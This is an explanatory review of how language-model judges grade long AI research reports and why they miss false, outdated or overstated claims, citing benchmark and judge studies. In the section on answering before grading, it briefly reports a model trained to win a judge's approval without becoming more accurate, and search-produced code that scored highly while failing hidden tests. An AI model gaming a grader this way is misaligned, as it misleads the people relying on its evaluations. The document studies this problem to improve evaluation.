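# How language-model judges miss factual errors, stale claims and broken reasoning in long reports

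## How a language model grades a long report

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that scores or compares text another system has produced. Developers use judges to rank AI systems, to pick the best of several drafts, and to supply the reward signal when they train new models. Deep research reports are among the harder things judges grade. An AI agent (a language model that can take actions such as searching the web) writes these long documents, with citations, after finding and reading many sources. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents. A typical request, from the 100 research tasks in *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), is for the size of the US market for enterprise AI services in 2024–2025, in dollars and with growth rates.

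Such a request has no answer key. Two experts will write different reports, and both may be good, as *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. Someone therefore has to read and judge each report, which is slow. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts a thorough review of one report at 30 to 60 minutes, even for a reader with PhD-level training. Its human check of four agents on 50 tasks took 225 hours. The language-model judge it settled on cost 13 cents per query. In all five earlier benchmarks that *DREAM* compares, a language model does the grading, either alone or inside a fixed sequence of steps.

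### One grading call

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes every grading call in the same form. The judge receives the type of evaluation, the criteria, the text to grade and, optionally, a reference to grade it against. It returns a result, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The inputs reach the model as one block of text, the prompt. A static judge has only the prompt and its stored knowledge, meaning what it learned in training up to a cutoff date. A tool-using judge can also search, open sources or run checks before it gives a verdict.

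Wang and colleagues print their prompts in full, which cover the usual formats. In pointwise judging, the model scores one report alone. To grade consistency, for instance, the judge receives the task, the whole report, a scoring table and an instruction to look for contradictions sentence by sentence. It lists the problems with quotations, counts them, gives a score and explains its reasoning in two or three sentences. A report scores 100 if it has no contradictions, 90 if it has one or two, and 10 if it has eighteen or more.

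Pairwise judging puts two reports in the prompt and asks the judge which is better. Wang and colleagues use it to compare depth of analysis. The judge gives each report up to five points on each of five aspects, such as how far it breaks an idea down into causes, and a report wins if it leads by more than one point. Judges can favour a report because of its position in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues run each pair in both orders and average the results.

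A rubric breaks the question into criteria that the judge marks one by one. For the market-size task, one item is "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?" Each item gets a 1 or 0, and the score is the share of items passed. The judge is instructed to give a 0 if any part of the requested information is missing, incorrect or incomplete. But it receives only the question, the rubric and the report, so it can recognise an incorrect market size only if it already knows the correct one or the report contradicts itself.

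Results in one of these formats do not reliably match results in another. Li and colleagues warn that a report that scores 5 on its own may lose a direct comparison with one that scored 4, and that a judge may prefer report A to B, B to C, and C to A. The amount of text judged at a time also matters. Holistic judging covers a whole report at once, while fine-grained judging covers a single passage, claim or step. Wang and colleagues tested the simplest holistic method, which gives one mark from 0 to 10 for each quality, and found that it agreed with people less than 60% of the time. The judges tended to form a general impression that the report was well written, and then rarely looked for faults.

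### True, current and well argued

Three properties of a report are easy to confuse with good prose and good citations. Take an invented sentence from a report dated December 2026:

"The Eskmouth bridge, which opened in 1962, charges drivers a £2 toll and carries a fifth fewer cars than in 2019, so the toll has moved commuters onto the train."

Suppose the report cites a newspaper for the opening year, a council web page for the toll and a traffic survey for the number of cars, and each cited page contains exactly what the sentence takes from it. The sentence reads well and its citations fully support it, but it is still wrong on all three points.

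The bridge opened in 1926, but the cited newspaper misprinted the year, so the claim is factually incorrect even though it matches its source. The claim about the toll is stale, meaning that it was once true but is false at the date the question is about. The toll was £2 when the council wrote its page in 2021, but it has been £3.50 since last year. The argument about the train lacks a warrant, which is a reason that links the evidence to the conclusion. Fewer cars on the bridge do not show that anybody took the train, because the report has no passenger figures and the closure of a factory on the far bank in 2020 could also explain the drop in traffic.

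A careful reader could catch the faulty inference from cars to trains by reading the report alone. The report contains no sign that the year and the toll are wrong, and the cited sources agree with it on both. To catch those faults, a reader would need another source or prior knowledge of Eskmouth.

### RACE and FACT

Many experiments on judges test the two scores of DeepResearch Bench, RACE for the quality of the report and FACT for its citations. The benchmark has 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, written by specialists in 22 fields.

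In RACE, the judge sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability from the task alone, before it sees any report. It then writes a weighted list of criteria under each. Du and colleagues give it an example to follow, from a task on remote work and commercial property. One criterion in the example is whether the article details the impact on offices, shops and industrial space, including vacancy rates, rents and valuations. An article could meet that criterion just as easily with the wrong vacancy rates.

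Next, a language model strips out every citation and the reference list, because long or complicated citation styles can disturb the marks. The judge then receives the task, the criteria, the report under test and a second report on the same task, the reference. It gives both reports a mark from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Weighted averages turn these marks into one score S for each report, and the final score is:

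RACE = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

On the published scale, which multiplies this by 100, a score of 50 means that the judge rated the report the same as the reference. A report that averages 7 against the reference's 8 scores 46.7. To reach 60, it would need an average 1.5 times the reference's.

Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that scored reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks. The reference spreads the scores out, but a score of 50 means only that the judge rated a report equal to the reference, so its meaning changes with the reference. The original references came from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025, and Google's agent predictably scored close to 50, at 48.88, ahead of OpenAI's at 46.98. *AgentDisCo* (2026), which introduces another research agent, applies RACE to new queries with that agent's reports as the references, so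 50 there means "as good as AgentDisCo". The judge can change too. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for RACE and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash for FACT, and the project's page, *deep research bench*, now lists both as superseded. With any judge and reference, a score near 50 is not evidence that a report is accurate, because the judge may miss a false figure that appears in both reports.

FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) checks a report claim by claim. The judge extracts each statement with the web address cited for it and merges duplicates. Software fetches the page, and the judge decides whether its text supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that pass, calculated for each task and then averaged. Effective citations is the average number of statements that pass per task. Google's agent averaged 111 effective citations at 81% accuracy,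 and Perplexity's averaged 31 at 90%.

*O-Researcher* (2026) misreads FACT as standing for "Factual Correctness", which is a different property. The misprinted year and the old toll at Eskmouth would both pass FACT, though neither is correct. The score also depends on the cited pages staying online, and *AgentDisCo* leaves it out because so many links go dead.

### Planted errors and balanced accuracy

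The usual way to test a judge is to measure how often it agrees with people. When Du and colleagues compared pairs of reports, RACE matched the human preference 71.3% of the time, slightly above the 68.4% at which the human experts agreed with each other. That is a respectable result for a measure of preference, but it doesn't show whether the humans or the model noticed a wrong figure deep in a report. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study by researchers at Yale and IBM that tests judges, also argues that an overall preference shows which output people favoured but very little about which faults a judge detects.

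Experts make many mistakes when asked to mark false claims directly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues hid claims with known answers in a study with PhD-level specialists, who judged 60.8% of them correctly when working unassisted.

Researchers test judges by planting errors in reports. They choose a passage and have an editor, usually another language model, introduce one defect of a chosen type without changing anything else, so they know the right verdict in advance. *Time to REFLECT* requires each edit to be local, plausible and minimal, so that a judge cannot succeed by noticing a change in length or style. Two human annotators then confirm that the edited version contains the fault, that the original does not, and that the edit introduced no other serious fault. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which plants errors in medical answers, also requires each error to be one that could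 plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or management.

The judge scores both versions. In *Time to REFLECT*, it succeeds only if it gives the original a higher mark, so a tie counts as a failure. A judge that detects no difference and gives both versions the same mark will therefore score close to 0%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Errors planted by a language model may not match the mistakes agents make unprompted. The Yale and IBM team looked at unedited agent runs to check that their fault types occur in practice. This check is better evidence that the types of error are realistic than that the planted examples are as subtle as real ones. The team also screened each original only for the fault they meant to plant, so the originals may contain other errors.

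Some experiments ask the judge to label items one at a time as faulty or sound. Plain accuracy is then a poor guide, because most items are sound. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and 10 are false. A judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. The judge that approves everything gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as chance. A stricter judge that flags 7 of the 10 false claims, and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 true ones, has a lower plain accuracy of 79% but a higher balanced accuracy of (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75.

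Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper from Meta, that a judge multiplies the true gap between two systems by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). For the stricter judge above, that factor is 0.5. If one agent gets 10% of its claims wrong and another 30%, this judge will report error rates of 25% and 35%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 10. At a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the measured gap disappears.

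Judges can do very well on a narrow enough question, such as whether a cited page supports a statement. When Du and colleagues tested FACT's judge on 100 statements paired with their cited pages, it agreed with people on 96% of the supported statements and 92% of the unsupported ones. If the human labels are correct, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.94.

### What the benchmarks measure

Checking a statement against a page is only a small part of grading a report. Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, had language models extract 48 grading criteria from the documentation and code of four benchmarks and group them by meaning. The resulting groups were presentation quality (clear writing and sensible structure), task compliance (whether the report answers the question and covers what it should), analytical depth (reasoning, weighing evidence and synthesis), and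 source quality (citation support and factual correctness).

Existing benchmarks grade presentation and task compliance extensively, and they grade source quality mainly through citation support. They do little to check directly whether claims are true, whether they are still true, and whether the reasoning holds up against outside evidence. Ben Avraham and colleagues use the term "Mirage of Synthesis" for the result, in which a report looks excellent because it is fluent and its citations match its claims, even though its facts, dates or logic are defective. They say this happens because the agent could search for evidence, while the judge usually cannot. In their experiments with well-cited falsehoods, outdated reports and damaged arguments, the existing scores they tested changed little or not at all.

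This diagnosis calls for some caution, because a language model did the sorting and the same paper offers a replacement for the benchmarks it criticises, a judge that does its own searching. But LiveResearchBench's prompts support the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues tell the judge to ignore factual accuracy when it grades consistency and when it looks for missing citations, on the grounds that accuracy is a separate criterion. The prompt for depth of analysis also excludes factual correctness. Yet none of the suite's six measures tests whether a claim is true. The closest is citation accuracy, for which a judge with web access opens the cited pages and checks that they support the claims.

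## Errors a judge cannot see without the sources, and what its own knowledge adds

In an example from RAGTruth, a public collection of AI answers in which human annotators have marked the errors, a user asks an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that it cannot determine the cost from them. The annotators marked this answer as wrong because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed the answer alone to a language-model judge and asked three times whether it contained an error. The judge found nothing wrong each time. When they added the three passages, the same judge flagged the answer and pointed to the price range.

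If the passages had said nothing about price, the same answer would have been right. A judge that sees only the answer receives identical input in both cases, so whichever verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them.

The error rate depends on how common each case is. Let p be the probability that an answer with this wording is right, given everything the judge knows. A judge that approves the answer errs with probability 1 − p, and a judge that flags it errs with probability p. Guessing at random does not help. If the judge flags the answer with probability q, then:

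error rate = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

When a judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones without the sources, it flags the same share q of both. Its error rate is then a weighted average of the proportions of right and wrong answers, so it cannot fall below the smaller proportion. If 80 of 100 such answers are right, the judge makes the fewest mistakes by approving them all and missing the 20 errors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it approves, is (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5 under any policy. Over a mixed set of answers, a judge can do better than 0.5 because some kinds of wording go with errors more often than others.

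Kumar and colleagues base the limit on the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its origin. A more capable judge only processes the same signal better, so to get past the limit it needs more information, either from the prompt or from its stored knowledge. Stored knowledge helps with only some errors. A judge that happened to know when the Eskmouth bridge opened could catch the misprinted year without a source. But however much a judge knew about building costs, it could not work out from that knowledge what three particular passages contain.

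### The same judge with and without the source

The argument proves that a limit exists but does not show how large it is. To measure it, Kumar and colleagues ran each judge twice on the same text, once with the source and once without, and kept the prompt, rubric and settings identical. They used seven public datasets that came with human labels or automatic checks, so they did not have to decide what counted as an error. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

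The team's cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The three judges' balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, a little above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Switching to a more expensive judge changed the score without the document by at most 0.022. By the formula from Collot and colleagues, these judges would measure a true gap of 20 points between two AI systems as about 3 points without the document and 11 or 12 with it.

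The judges had to quote the faulty text in 300 RAGTruth answers. Their F1 scores can range from 0 to 1, and a score is high only if the judge finds most of the text marked as faulty and flags little else. Opus, the strongest judge, scored 0.217 without the source passages, while a mid-tier judge that had them scored 0.336. Both scores are low, but the mid-tier judge did much better because it could check the answers against the passages.

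Judges without the source mostly erred by flagging too much. They marked 73–80% of the text in error-free RAGTruth answers as wrong, compared with 25–57% for judges that had the source passages. The pattern was similar on FRANK, a set of news summaries with a label for each sentence. Without the article, Gemini caught 93% of the false sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer of the false ones.

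A judge that cannot tell true sentences from false ones may flag nearly everything, or it may flag nearly nothing and give high marks to a false report. The instructions probably have a lot to do with which it does. The prompts here told the judges to look for defects and named the kinds to look for, whereas most report-grading prompts ask how good the text is. On RAGTruth and FRANK, the team also ran each judge three times and counted a complaint if it appeared in any run.

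Checking the answer for internal contradictions did not make up for the missing source. When Kumar and colleagues added this check, the judge found 30% of the marked errors, down from 65%, and false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The faulty answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources. The LiveResearchBench prompt that looks for contradictions sentence by sentence would presumably miss such errors too.

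Gemini found 514 of 562 marked errors in a larger RAGTruth sample when it had the passages, and 366 without them. This comparison calls for caution because it relies on a small language model to decide whether a complaint matches a marked error. The advantage disappeared under a stricter rule based on quoted words, because a judge that quotes almost everything is bound to quote the errors. The LLM-AggreFact and F1 scores do not depend on this matching step.

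The source also helped much less with summaries of long documents, where it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The team suspects that the judge could not make use of a source that long. This matters for deep research reports, which may cite dozens of long pages.

### How much of the source a judge needs

In the house example, the judge needed one sentence from one passage. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a few sentences are enough more generally. For each claim in 166 RAGTruth answers, they picked out the three closest source sentences. The selected sentences made up 11% of the source. A judge that saw only those sentences found 90.8% of the marked errors, against 92.7% with the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the team had set in advance. Showing the judge only the other 89% of the source nearly tripled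 the false alarms.

Placing the right source among up to ten unrelated documents lowered the judge's recall by 2 to 5 points. Replacing it with the source for a different question was much worse, raising false alarms to 20.9 per error-free answer, from 12.4 with no source. The judge also caught more of the marked errors than it had with no source, but only because it flagged more overall.

A correct reference answer can also make a judge less accurate. FRANK includes a human-written summary of each article, and many evaluation pipelines have something similar. When the judge was given only this summary, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither the summary nor the article. With only the article, it scored 0.769. Adding the summary lowered that to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. This is probably because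 two good summaries of the same article include different facts. If a true sentence covers something the reference leaves out, the judge reports it as unsupported, apparently even when it also has the article that confirms it.

References helped where a question had only one right answer. On short questions from the HaluEval dataset, the judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the background text and 0.645 with neither. The reference answer helped partly because a correct answer repeats it. Deep research reports are more like news summaries, since two good reports on one question will include different facts. Kumar and colleagues did not test RACE, which uses its reference report to set the scale and not as evidence. Still, a judge that sees a claim in only one of the two reports could easily draw the same wrong conclusion.

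A checker that has the source does not have to be a large language model. The team also built one from a small entailment model, which only estimates whether one statement follows from another. They used it to link each claim in an answer to the source sentences that support or contradict it, then used the resulting graph to identify errors. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph method found 92.7% of the marked errors and Gemini found 91.5%. It raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with Gemini's 7.5. It failed on text that paraphrases its source, flagging 96% of the faulty summaries but also 92% of the correct ones. Research reports paraphrase constantly, so this checker would not suit them.

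Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions, each with a numerical target. They tested 81, of which 32 met their target and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were written. The comparisons between judges with and without the source mostly held up, but attempts to use information theory to predict which items a judge would get wrong mostly failed. The theory gives good reason to expect a gap between the two kinds of judge, but only the measurements are evidence of its size. The team also had AI systems revise their answers using reports from judges that lacked the source, and some of those answers got worse.

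### When stored knowledge and the reference disagree

In one of these experiments, which used HaluEval questions, a judge that saw the question and answer but no background text flagged 54% of the correct answers. When it saw only the answer, it flagged 20%. Kumar and colleagues think that the question, though it contained no evidence about the answer, prompted the judge to recall an answer from its stored knowledge and treat that as the reference. This explanation is tentative because the wording of the two prompts also differed.

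*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by giving judges a reference answer that contradicts their own knowledge and checking whether they still grade by it.

Take the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan. The researchers swapped it for another answer of the same type from the same dataset, which in this case was Bing Russell. (In a milder version, GPT-5 supplied a plausible wrong answer.) They kept only swaps that conflicted with the judge's own belief. GPT-4o then wrote one full-sentence answer to match each reference. Two references and two answers make four pairings:

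| Reference | Answer under test | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The judge's job was to compare the answer with the reference, whatever it believed about tigers. Lee and colleagues calculated the share of right verdicts with the original references and with the swapped ones, and subtracted:

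accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that graded only by its own beliefs would get every swapped pairing wrong. The table gives the results in percentage points for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
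| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 |

With swapped references, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference. There is good evidence that the judge's stored knowledge caused this. The gap almost vanished when the researchers chose a swapped reference that agreed with the judge's belief. The gap was larger when the swapped-in name was a famous person, and smaller for questions whose answers change quickly, where a model's beliefs are likely to be weaker.

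Lee and colleagues' conclusion that more capable judges do not solve the problem is right if capability means the number of parameters, but the paper's results contradict it as a claim about stronger models in general. On a set of general-knowledge questions, for example, Qwen-2.5-32B had a gap of 30.4 points and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B had one of 23.7. GPT-5, released in August 2025, never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, with either kind of swap.

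Training a model to reason before it answers seems to account for much of the improvement. The gap for the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B was little more than a quarter of the ordinary version's, although for the smaller Qwen-3-4B the difference was slight. But telling GPT-4o, an older model, to think step by step widened its gap on SciQ from 48.7 points to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which this instruction had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had argued from its own knowledge against the reference. A blunt instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 34.1.

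A small gap does not mean that a judge can spot false claims. Judges score well in the experiment by setting aside what they know, which is right if the reference is reliable. If the reference is the newspaper that misprinted the year of the Eskmouth bridge, a judge that follows it will approve the wrong year, and only a judge that trusted its own memory would object. Judges can also rely too much on what they are shown. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges that had an incomplete record of amendments caught fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts.

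### Answering before grading

A judge can deliberately use its own knowledge by working out an answer before it grades another. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model to win the approval of a judge that had no reference answers. After training, the judge approved more of the model's answers, but they were no more accurate. Telling the judge to check each answer step by step helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. Zhou then had the judge commit to its own answer first and accept the model's only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer when it compared the two.

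The judge itself may be wrong. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, looked for this problem in small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions in batches of eight. Half of each solution's score came from tests the search could use, and half from the opinion of a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The best two solutions seeded the next batch, for twelve rounds and 96 solutions. Gozel used a separate set of hidden tests to check which solutions worked.

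One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs with a standard judging prompt, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions got high scores but failed the hidden tests. A typical one merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch. The judge found the line responsible, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to solve the task first, no solution that failed the hidden tests got a high score in either run. The judge's own solution, which Gozel began recording partway through the experiment, was correct.

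On a task that involved reading durations from text, the same change raised the number of highly scored but faulty solutions from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted badly formed durations and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the solutions settled at exactly the same pass rate while their scores stayed close to perfect.

Gozel also asked each judge to solve the tasks directly, three times each, which cost pennies. Opus solved the range-merging task once in three attempts, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Neither solved the duration task. When Haiku judged the range-merging task with the standard prompt, only 4 of the 96 solutions got high scores but failed the hidden tests, so a model's general strength was a poor guide to whether it could judge this task. The evidence is thin, because there were only four small tasks and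 only two left any room for error. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. But the check is cheap enough for anyone to repeat on their own tasks.

Few people seem to have the judge answer first. Gozel examined the default judging prompts in eight popular software packages and found 24 to which the method could apply. None used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the other answer already in view, the approach that did badly in Zhou's test.

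To answer first when checking a research report, a judge would have to produce an independent answer for every important claim. A static judge would have to do this from memory, and could not give last year's toll at Eskmouth. The method is more promising when the judge can build its answer from evidence. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the values that AI agents enter when they use a tool. The judges were less likely to accept a correct value if their input contained nothing explicit to compare it with. All six judges did better when they worked out the expected value from the agent's full history before looking at the value under test.

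### Scientific falsehoods from memory

Stored knowledge should help a judge with basic science, because textbooks and websites often repeat the same facts. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) took popular answers from a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit and had a language model falsify each one, either by reversing a statement or by swapping a key term, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Human annotators kept 1,001 of the altered answers as plausible but false. Language-model judges then had to say whether an answer was sound without consulting a source.

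GPT-4o was right 67% of the time and the best model, Gemma-3-27B, 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did worse, at 60%, when it saw the original and altered answers side by side, although this should be easier because the judge only has to choose between them. It located 47% of the swapped terms, and when the researchers marked the place for it, it restored the original term only 28% of the time. Across the models, about 61% of wrong guesses about the location pointed to unrelated text, often a prominent technical term.

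These figures may overstate the problem. Three annotators agreed with one another on only 73% of a sample of 100, so a few of the labels are probably disputable. The test also included no reasoning models, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the swapped-reference experiment suggests that old results may no longer apply. On the other hand, claims in research reports tend to be more obscure and more recent than the ones in these answers, so a model is less likely to have learned them.

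*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that is mainly of historical interest. A person planted errors in good Korean answers, and the researchers kept the 54 errors that three reviewers all recognised as false. One error changed the start of the Japanese colonial period in Korea from 1910 to 1110. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each mentioned the error in 9 of the 54 cases. They did well when a whole paragraph was wrong, but of the 34 errors that changed only a word or so, GPT-4o caught one and Claude none. When they could compare against the original answer, GPT-4o identified 26 of the 54 errors and Claude 32.

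The prompt for scoring a single answer included a reference answer worth full marks, so the judges in this experiment were not working from memory alone. Their instructions were to assess the response's quality against a rubric, with no mention of looking for falsehoods. By contrast, the judges that Kumar and colleagues told to look for defects flagged most of the text. The judge models in the two studies are two years apart, so the comparison is loose, but both results fit the idea that a judge's instructions affect how much it flags more than how well it tells true from false.

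### A judge that agreed with people on 94% of facts

Some results look far better. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark facts in long answers, and the model agreed with a human annotator about 94% of the time on a test set of 50 answers. Without the source, the same model was among the judges that scored no higher than 0.587 on LLM-AggreFact.

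The difference arises because the judge had the correct answers. Each long answer responded to a request that combined five factual questions, such as when the First Punic War took place and which two powers fought in it. The judge's prompt listed each question with its correct answer, which came from Wikipedia and had been checked by the researchers. Gemini had to find the part of the text that dealt with each question, compare it with the supplied answer and mark it 1 or 0. It could overrule a supplied answer based on common knowledge, but was instructed to do so sparingly.

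The 94% measures how well a judge can match statements in a long text to known answers. It is good evidence that a judge can be accurate on long texts when it knows what to look for. The judge is unlikely to have scored this high by approving everything, because most of the 16 models tested got only 30–50% of the facts right.

The answers were also easier to judge than a research report because the models were told to be clear and concise, and every question had a single short answer. A deep research report contains claims that nobody listed beforehand, and some of its errors will be in facts that the person who requested it never thought to ask about. To use Gemini in the same way, someone would first have to extract those claims and find the right answer for each one.

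## Fluency, length and confident wording

A judge that has neither the sources nor the correct answers must rely mostly on a report's wording. It may then change its verdict when an edit affects only the style, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points, or keep its verdict when an edit changes the meaning, such as turning "may reduce traffic" into "reduces traffic". Most research on bias in judges has tested for the first fault, so a judge could pass all of those tests and still overlook a change in what a report claims.

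### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give each judge two scores. Invariance, S, is the share of style edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaning edits after which the verdict changes. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) is the edited text, then:

S = P( J(T(x)) = J(x) ), over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

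R = P( J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) ), over edits that change the correct verdict

The size of an edit does not determine which score it counts towards, because changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false, while rewriting a paragraph may leave its meaning unchanged.

Both scores are necessary because a useless judge can get full marks on either one alone. A judge that gives every text 7 out of 10 never changes its verdict, so it scores S = 1 for invariance and R = 0 for sensitivity. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two scores gives both judges 0.5, which exposes them. But an average of 0.63 could come from a judge that misses most changes in meaning or from one that reacts to formatting, and those problems need different fixes.

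Chen and colleagues measured the scores on scientific sentences, asking whether each one claimed more than its evidence supported. One language model made small edits, and a second checked that the facts were still the same. Three people then compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original. The team kept an edit only if a majority agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 meaning edits and 96 style edits. People made this decision because a model might share the judges' blind spots. In an early version, a model was also used in this decision, and it rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more confident. In each case, its output described the change but called it unimportant.

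The judges graded the sentences on a numerical scale, and cut-offs turned the grades into verdicts. The researchers set the cut-offs so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the style edits, because otherwise a judge that changed its verdicts erratically could seem sensitive to changes in meaning. The last two columns of the table split R by type of meaning edit.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
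|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

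On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning. Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the changes in meaning.

True sensitivity may be somewhat higher than measured, because a judge can notice a change and still give a grade on the same side of the cut-off. Some judges also used so few different grades that the team had little choice about where to put the cut-off. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same sentence twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. This random variation is unlikely to explain its lead, though, because it would also have changed the verdicts on the style edits.

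The style edits covered formatting, formality and clause order. The researchers had also planned to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but they left those edits out because the annotators could not agree that the meaning had stayed the same. The high S therefore does not apply to length.

### Scope and strength

A writer can overstate a finding by applying it to too many cases or by sounding too sure of it. Here is an invented sentence about Eskmouth with one edit of each kind:

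- Original: "Higher tolls may reduce traffic on the Eskmouth bridge."
- Wider scope: "Higher tolls may reduce traffic on all toll bridges."
- Greater strength: "Higher tolls reduce traffic on the Eskmouth bridge."

Scope is the range of cases a claim covers, and strength is how firmly the writer commits to it. The judges changed their verdict after 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a difference of 12.1 percentage points (uncertainty range 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges changed their verdict more often after scope edits, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.3 points.

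Detection rates differ more between individual types of edit than between the two averages. Judges caught 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge, such as "may". Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted that deletions would be hard to catch because they leave no word for the judge to react to. That can't be the whole explanation, because judges also missed three quarters of the edits that added a word such as "substantially".

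The boundary between the strength and scope groups is also debatable. Chen and colleagues count removing a condition, such as "in dry weather", as a change in strength, but it also makes the claim cover more cases. Judges caught 37.9% of these edits, a far higher rate than for the other strength edits. Moving them to the scope group would widen the gap to about 0.16, so the team's choice does not create the gap.

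These figures show that the judges usually don't lower a text's score for overconfident wording, but not that they raise it. Judges like these are therefore unlikely to penalize a research agent that drops the hedges from its sources.

All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and the best caught six times as many changes as the worst, so the average is a poor guide to how the strongest judges perform. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models. The researchers tested five judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by having them compare two correct answers to the same question, one clearer than the other. When the researchers replaced the clearer answer with a version whose reasoning they had deliberately ruined, the five judges changed their verdict in 89–97% of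 cases, compared with 62% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

But the inserted errors were crude. In one example, the solution to a shopping problem divided a price by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. A missing "may" is much harder to notice, so these judges could catch nonsense and still miss it. Stronger judges would probably beat 0.319, but these experiments don't show by how much.

Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that prompting for accuracy has opposite effects on scope and strength, but in the body of the paper they list this as a prediction they have not yet tested.

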